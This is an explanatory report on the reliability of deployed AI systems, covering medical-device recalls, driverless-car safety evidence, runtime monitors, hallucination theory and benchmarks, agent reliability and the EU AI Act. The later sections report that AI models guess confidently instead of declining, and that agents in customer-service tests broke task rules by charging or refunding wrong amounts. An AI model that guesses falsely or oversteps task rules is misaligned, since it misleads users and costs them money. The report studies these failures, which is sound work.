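The broadest field evidence comes from recalls of AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

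The link to missing validation is weaker in a later analysis. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjustment for other features, devices with missing study information had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Hardware was more strongly associated with recall. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that included hardware and 2.1% of those that were only software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, and a recall for faulty hardware is not evidence of how well the predictor works.

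Recall rates also don't reflect how much each device is used, so a product used on ten patients counts as much as one used on a million. Driverless-car records at least include the miles driven. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found lower recall rates for AI devices than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, but people may also use them less or fail to notice their errors. A missed pneumonia is harder to notice than a pump that stops working, because it may look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

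Studies done before authorisation fill few of these gaps. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) found reports of clinical performance studies for only half of the devices. Most of these studies used past data, and 2% were randomised trials. Studies on past data may overstate performance. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that software for detecting bleeding in the brain did worse in studies that followed new patients.

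Published evaluations are also a selective sample. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the Epic model, but most have published nothing about how it performs. Hospitals that publish tend to have research staff, who may set up and maintain the software more carefully, and companies have little reason to publish poor results. Field studies can show that a particular version worked or failed at a particular place and time, but this selection prevents them from giving a failure rate for deployed predictors in general. A hospital considering the X-ray classifier would learn more from a silent trial on its own patients than from published evaluations.

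## What keeps the system safe when the predictor fails?

Even a predictor that does well in a silent trial will make errors in use. How much harm those errors do depends largely on the system around the predictor, including its fallback plan.

### Limits on where the system operates

The simplest protection is to declare an operating domain, the conditions in which the system may work, and to prevent it from running outside them. Regulators can make this binding. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger domain, including San Diego and Sacramento, for the driverless taxi company Waymo, according to the company's *Advice Letter 0004*.

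A declared domain protects people only if the system detects inputs outside that domain before making predictions on them. Suppose the hospital limits its classifier to images from the old scanner, using the scanner name stored in each image file. An update then leaves the name blank in 5% of new-scanner files, and the software treats a blank name as the old scanner. Out of 1,000 new-scanner images, 50 reach the classifier, which gets five or six of them wrong (these figures, like all the others for the hospital, are invented).

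### A monitor and a simpler controller

A runtime monitor checks a predictor's output while the system is working and switches to a simpler fallback when the output looks unsafe. In a driverless car, for example, a trained planner might choose the speed while a short separate program checks that the car can still stop in time. If it can't, the program hands control to a basic braking controller. Engineers can prove properties of the checking program and the braking controller, which are both short, even though nobody can verify the planner completely.

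A car with speed $v$, a delay of $t$ before braking and a deceleration of $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch while at least 90 metres of clear road remain. The proof assumes that the car measures the clear road correctly. If the planner and the monitor use the same vision model and it misses a row of cones, the monitor does not switch.

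A monitor can also use the predictor's own confidence, as in selective prediction, but that fails when the predictor is confidently wrong. Suppose a predictor fails in 1 of 1,000 cases, the monitor notices 95% of these failures, and the fallback then works 99% of the time. The share of cases with an unhandled failure is

$$0.001 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01) \approx 0.00006$$

or 6 in 100,000. Most of these are failures that the monitor missed, so improving the fallback would hardly help. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in 2% of normal cases, there are about 21 false alarms for every real one, and staff may start to ignore them.

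### Stopping, or asking a person

X-ray software can safely give no answer if someone reads the image soon. A car can pull over, but stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft has to keep flying. Stopping can also be against the rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that driverless cars must leave if they are already inside.

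Many systems hand difficult cases to a person or rely on one to supervise throughout. People are poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous, which wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

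A human check can lose most of its benefit when the person relies too heavily on the predictor. Suppose the classifier misses 50 patients with pneumonia. A radiologist who has not seen its answers would overlook 10% of them, leaving 5 undiagnosed. If seeing the answer "no pneumonia" first causes the radiologist to overlook 60%, 30 go undiagnosed. The hospital could have radiologists record their own reading before seeing the software's answer, but the software would then save them no time.

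### Two models instead of one

Redundancy means using several components so that the system works even if one fails. If two components each fail once in 1,000 cases, and do so independently, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose a share $\beta$ of each component's failures has a cause that affects both. With a failure probability of $p$ for each, the probability that both fail is

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

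If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the joint failure rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. Even if only one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, the joint rate is double what it would be under independence.

Components can also fail together because some cases are harder for both. Suppose the hospital buys a second classifier with the same error rates as the first, 1% on old-scanner images and 11% on new-scanner ones, and the errors are independent within each group. If $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a classifier errs on an image of type $x$, both err with probability

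$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here $p$ is the overall error rate of 2%. The expected proportion of joint errors is $0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.11^2 = 0.0013$, or 13 in 10,000 images, rather than the 4 given by multiplying 2% by 2%. The second classifier is still useful, because if a radiologist reads the 374 images in 10,000 on which the two disagree, the software's undetected errors fall from 200 to 13.

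The best-known test of whether failures are independent used ordinary programs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program. The versions were run on a million inputs and failed on an average of 0.07% of them. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later experiments confirmed this.

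Trained models probably have even more in common, because developers often use the same data and the same pretrained networks. Classifiers trained on one archive are likely to share its shortcuts, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* found that separately trained image classifiers make many of the same mistakes. Training several models with different random seeds therefore gives only limited protection. Components that use different information, such as an X-ray and a blood test, should share fewer failures.

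A short test also cannot establish independence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely produce no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

### Faults below the model

A correct model can still give wrong answers if the hardware fails. Computers commonly store each weight in a network as 32 binary digits, and radiation or a worn memory chip can flip one of them. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit changes it by less than one ten-millionth, but flipping the highest digit of the exponent changes the weight to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which can ruin every prediction that uses it.

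Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit flips, and a checksum can detect changes to the stored weights. Running the same network on two processors and comparing the results catches many calculation errors. This comparison doesn't catch a pneumonia that the network misses, because both copies give the same wrong answer.

Unlike hardware wear, software bugs are present from the start and cause a failure whenever an input triggers them. Many produce no error message. Suppose the classifier is built for brightness values from 0 to 1, and an update to the image viewer makes it send values from 0 to 255. The classifier still returns a diagnosis, possibly with very high confidence. Running a fixed set of images with known outputs through the system after every update would catch this. The test scores in earlier sections do not cover such faults unless the testers used the complete system,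 from scanner to screen.

### How much testing a low failure rate takes

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would need about 82 years to complete 3 million trials. The trials also have to resemble actual use, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the developer changes the system.

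Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average time between failures is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the problem. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

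Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they run. X-ray software is a candidate. At a tenth of a second per image, it could process 3 million images in three and a half days, but somebody would need to know the right diagnosis for each one.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The report concludes that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale.

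Some engineers consider this too pessimistic. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its miles without accidents. Developers also have evidence from design and earlier tests.

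How much that evidence helps depends on how strong it is. Suppose a car's fatal crash rate is either one per billion miles or one per 50 million, and the car has driven 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Engineers who were 90% sure of the lower rate before the driving can now be 96% sure, but those who were 50% sure can be only 72% sure. The same researcher adds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

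### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is about Kalra and Paddock's lower figure. The company still considers this too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. The cars also ran many versions of the software over those miles.

The evidence is much stronger for injuries. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%. Waymo's cars had only about 3 of these crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so by chance alone the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to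 99%.

Similarly, an independent IIHS study found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It had 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study had to rely on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outside researchers cannot calculate their crash rates.

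### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks in April and May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes six cars that passed closure signs on freeway ramps in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume it on 25 June.

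The problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that on 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Its cars had been allowed on freeways in five of 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

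The low crash rate is compatible with the failure in closed lanes. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in October and November. But even a comparison that included freeways might not reveal the danger. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a closed lane, and the injury rate there is 1,000 times Waymo's average. The overall rate would rise by only 1%, and the reduction would still be 82%. But the risk to a road worker behind the cones depends on the rate in closed lanes.

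The incidents also show common-cause failure on the road. Waymo's cars share their software, so several can make the same mistake in the same place, as seven did on 18 May. Human drivers are less likely to all make the same mistake on the same day.

Other recalls reveal different weaknesses in the fallback. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road but slow down instead of stopping, so the response was inadequate even though the monitoring worked. NHTSA records that Waymo updated its maps and restricted driving in bad weather while it developed a repair. The interim remedy for closed lanes was also a smaller operating domain.

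A repair needs its own evidence that it works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for school buses but set off again too early. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations that led the regulator to open a new inquiry happened after the update.

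### Safety cases and standards

Testing alone cannot show that serious failures are rare enough, so developers combine it with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital's main claim might be that patients are no worse off with the software than without it. One supporting claim would be that no image from the new scanner gets an automatic diagnosis, with tests of the filter as evidence. The blank scanner names would disprove this supporting claim, and the hospital would have to revise the case.

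Waymo says it uses a safety case to establish an "absence of unreasonable risk" before releasing a version of its software, and then checks that conclusion against crash data after release. If it followed this process for the June update, its evidence on closed lanes was not good enough.

Several engineering standards guide such work, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for road vehicles. ISO 26262, the older of the two, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a flipped bit in memory. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a car fails to recognise roadworks. Developers following it look for hazardous situations they have not thought of and reduce the risk from those they know. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on machine learning in vehicles, including training data and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which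 requires less agreement than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address but leaves the design and the acceptable level of risk largely to the developer.

That flexibility lets the standards cover very different systems, but two companies can comply with UL 4600 and accept different levels of risk. There is also no clear point at which to stop searching for unknown hazards. If test cars cover 300,000 miles without meeting a new kind of hazard, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of one every 100,000 miles, or ten in every million miles driven by the fleet.

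Ashmore expects that standards will not require developers to measure software reliability, because measurement isn't always practical. Developers who do only what a standard requires may then miss chances to reduce risk where measurement would have worked. Littlewood is more sceptical of measurement, and finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

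A safety case can also merely confirm what its writers already believe. After a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A supplier with years of good test scores could easily make the same mistake, so the hospital should ask somebody independent to look for flaws in the argument.

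## Do the guarantees hold for language models and agents?

The X-ray classifier does one task and gives one of two answers, so the hospital knows what to test. People use language models for almost anything, and an agent built on one can also search records, send messages and run programs. Much of their training is still ERM, but several assumptions behind the guarantees no longer hold.

### Which parts of the training are ERM

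A language model with weights $\theta$ gives every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far. In pretraining, the developer minimises the average loss over $m$ tokens of text:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \ln p_\theta(x_r \mid x_1,\dots,x_{r-1})$$

Pretraining a language model is ERM, with the preceding text as the features and the next token as the label. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the compression bounds for language models needed an inequality for sequences. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on example answers.

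The corresponding risk is the expected loss on more text of the same kind, which doesn't measure whether an answer is true. There is also no fixed target distribution to sample from, because people keep finding new uses for a model after its release.

Reinforcement learning is further from ERM. The model writes an answer $y$ to a task $x$, a program or another model gives it a reward $r(x,y)$, and training tries to increase

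$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

In ERM, the examples stay the same whichever hypothesis the developer tries. When a language model is trained on its own answers, every update changes the data. Part of the theory still applies if the tasks are an independent random sample, because each task then counts as a single example. Zhu, Alur and Kang's bounds for mathematics and coding treat tasks this way.

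An agent's actions also change its later inputs. Suppose the hospital tries an agent that handles referrals (an invented case, like the other hospital examples). The supplier tests each step on records of human staff's work, where all the earlier steps are right, and finds a 1% error rate. In use, one wrong booking leaves the agent with a calendar unlike any in those records. If the agent then gets every later step wrong, a 100-step task has about 37 wrong steps on average instead of one.

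### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark questions appear on the web, often with their answers, and can end up in the training text. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of a test and answers the rest with accuracy $a$, its score is $c + (1-c)a$. With $a = 60\%$ and $c = 30\%$, this leakage raises the score from 60% to 72%.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected the results, so it built a new set from vulnerabilities of June to August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's score on the new set as 39.0%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5% to 11.5%. Memorisation may not fully explain these drops, since the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit.

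Comparing public and private questions of the same kind is a better check. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes this comparison for 86 models. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so memorising the public questions seems to have made little difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that 60% of its overall index now relies on tests with private questions or answers.

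### Why pretraining produces false statements

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that minimising the pretraining loss leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their proof compares generating statements with classifying statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements to classify come from the training distribution, and the other half are picked at random from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of plausible errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.

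Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. Each of these has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the model writes one of them more than 10% of the time. Now suppose the judge instead rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text. A calibrated model also gives the statements below the threshold a total probability of 10%. If errors far outnumber valid statements, the valid ones can account for little of that 10%, so most of it goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives

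$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

Birthdays are a clear case because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern reveals a date that is missing from the training text. The share of birthday statements that appear exactly once in the text estimates how much is missing. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the text grows. With perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for 100 million training statements and at least 8% for one million.

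The argument requires $\delta$ to be small, and Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so a sufficiently flexible model would learn to make that correction.

Hallucinations are not inevitable after further training. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it is a very poor model of the training text.

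### Exam-style scoring

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains, on average,

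$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is positive only if $p > t$. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure loses 3 points on average by guessing.

The theorem about pretraining has strict assumptions, including error-free training text and test questions from the same distribution as the training text. False statements in the training text would probably lead to more errors, so assuming there are none does little to weaken the conclusion. The definition of an error affects the conclusion more. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.

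The claim about scoring shows what an ideal test-taker would do and is not a theorem about real training. A count of benchmarks also does not measure how much developers optimise for them.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience measures guessing directly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The current version has 3,000.

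*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These are not the shares of all questions that the models get wrong, because the rate leaves out right answers. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The missing figures in this table follow approximately from the published ones:

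| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives many more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than twice as many wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about three times the benefit of a right one.

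Developers can reduce guessing considerably without losing right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This supports the view that much of the guessing comes from how developers train models after pretraining.

Scoring has also begun to change. In the October 2026 version of the firm's index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. A model that gets half the questions right and gives wrong answers to half of the rest then gains from answering another question only if its answer has at least about a 67% chance of being right.

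### When wrong answers look confident

A model can decline to guess only if something distinguishes its guesses from the facts it has learned. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tested what happens when a shortcut hides that difference. The researchers wrote profiles of 20,000 invented people and linked surnames to attributes such as birth city. They could set the strength of the link, $\rho$, from 0 (no link) to 1 (the surname determines the attribute). They trained small language models on half of the profiles and held out the other half.

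Some methods that detect hallucinations from the model's confidence or internal activations worked well at $\rho = 0$, but most of them did badly at $\rho = 0.9$. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about strangers also became less effective as the link grew stronger, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

High confidence is partly justified in this experiment. If strangers follow the same pattern, an answer based on the surname is right about nine times in ten at $\rho = 0.9$. But the wrong answers look just like the right ones, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

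The researchers also tested GPT-5 and three open models on real factual questions. They estimated a shortcut's strength roughly, by counting how often the names in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The models' confidence rose with this overlap. On the two smaller models, most detectors were barely better than chance where the overlap was greatest. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

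### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without error with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$, and a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. To reach 90% over 100 steps, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Errors may also be concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose 90% of tasks cause no errors, while in the other 10% each step fails one time in ten. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent completes 90% of the 100-step tasks. The hospital cannot work out the success rate for complete tasks from the average for single steps, so it has to test complete tasks.

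### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues gave complete tasks to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web research and work with files, and 26 of the original 50 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which another team had found errors. Each model attempted every task five times.

If a model succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

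$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

Consistency is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, 0.36 if it succeeds in four out of five attempts, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Average consistency was low for all the models. This matters to users because an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly solve a task at least once in five attempts, but has only a 33% chance of solving it all five times.

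The researchers also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Some models did much worse on the reworded versions, although the newest generally improved a little. Most models handled simulated tool faults well, even though these seem harder to deal with than a change of wording.

Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. On GAIA, however, their confidence did not distinguish successes from failures any better than that of older models. Newer models also broke the rules of the customer-service tasks less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

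The overall reliability score rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The consistency measure may account for part of this. A model that fails a task five times out of five scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, although most users would prefer the second. The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and the newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With only 26 tasks, success on 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 91% for the success rate, and repeating the same tasks does little to narrow it.

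### Same input, different output

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so that the language model always chose the most probable token. Results can still differ between runs because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of its additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1.

A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the servers add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when two are almost equally probable. All the text after that token may then change too, and an agent may take a different action.

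Rounding may not explain all the variation between runs. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so some of the variation may have come from random sampling.

This makes errors harder to investigate. If an agent books the wrong scan, running the same request again may produce the right booking, so the hospital needs a log of everything the agent read and did. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove the rounding differences, but it is usually slower. It doesn't make the agent less sensitive to rewording, because a reworded request is a different input.

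### Guarantees that survive

A test interval remains valid despite random variation. If the hospital draws referrals at random, runs the complete agent once on each and counts the failures, the binomial interval applies to the failure rate for whole tasks. This holds regardless of how the developer trained the model or how errors within a task depend on one another. If the agent completes 300 tasks without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

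As with other systems, the count starts again after any change, including a change to the agent's instructions or tools. The hospital also has to reset the test system after each task, so that a wrong booking does not affect the next task.

The same calculation works for public benchmarks. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% is calculated over the roughly 1,260 of 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions that it did not answer fully correctly, so the rate has a 95% margin of about 2 points. That margin applies to similar questions, not to the ones the hospital's staff would ask.

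Conformal methods still work on a fixed task. Suppose the hospital wants a language model to answer staff questions about drug guidelines and to give wrong answers to no more than 2% of all questions. With 999 checked past questions, conformal risk control again allows a total loss of 19, which here means 19 wrong answers. The hospital chooses the lowest confidence threshold that keeps wrong answers within this limit, and sends a question to a pharmacist when the model's confidence is below it.

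This guarantee still holds when the model relies on shortcuts. But if shortcuts make the model as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the threshold has to be so high that the pharmacist gets nearly every question. The guarantee no longer holds after a new drug guideline, because the guideline causes a concept shift.

Neither method rules out a rare and disastrous action by an agent, so the hospital should also limit what the agent can do. If the database rejects all the agent's requests to delete records, the agent cannot delete a patient's history, whatever the model outputs.

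## What must a provider show under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act turns some of the 2019 guidelines' recommendations into law, but only for high-risk systems. For a trained predictor, the central provision is Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must comply with it. In the X-ray example, the supplier is the provider, and the hospital is a deployer, which must use the software according to its instructions.

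### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an independent body to assess the product. Software that diagnoses pneumonia is a medical device and would generally need such an assessment, so the X-ray classifier is high-risk.

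A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement. A system with one of these uses does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

In 2026 the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. A program that arranges X-rays on a radiologist's screen to save time would not normally count, but it would if a fault could endanger patients. The Commission has released draft guidelines on classification, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

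Article 15 applies to a high-risk system built on a general-purpose language model, but not to the model itself. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties under Article 55, including adversarial testing and cybersecurity.

### The new dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

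| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If the supplier lawfully sells even one copy of the X-ray classifier before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The text does not settle whether retraining on new images is a significant change. If it is, retraining would end the exemption, which gives the supplier a reason not to update an ageing model.

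The amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already contained cars and aircraft, so Article 15 no longer applies directly to products such as the AI in a factory robot. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act.

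Medical devices stay in Section A, where Article 15 applies directly, but the Commission can limit individual duties if the product law already gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits, so the supplier does not yet know exactly which duties it will have.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and no rule sets a maximum error rate. The supplier could present the system's error rate for each scanner, with its 95% interval, alongside the error rate of radiologists on the same images.

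The supplier also defines the intended purpose. If it restricts the software to the old scanner, the 11% error rate no longer counts against the declared use. The supplier would then need evidence that the software rejects new-scanner images, including those with a blank scanner name.

Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It places no duty on the provider, but until such methods exist, the provider has to choose and defend its own tests.

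Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The technical documentation must also give the accuracy for particular groups of people. Read literally, this covers a breakdown by age or sex but not by scanner. Article 13 partly closes this gap by requiring the instructions to mention known or foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, which clearly include a change of scanner.

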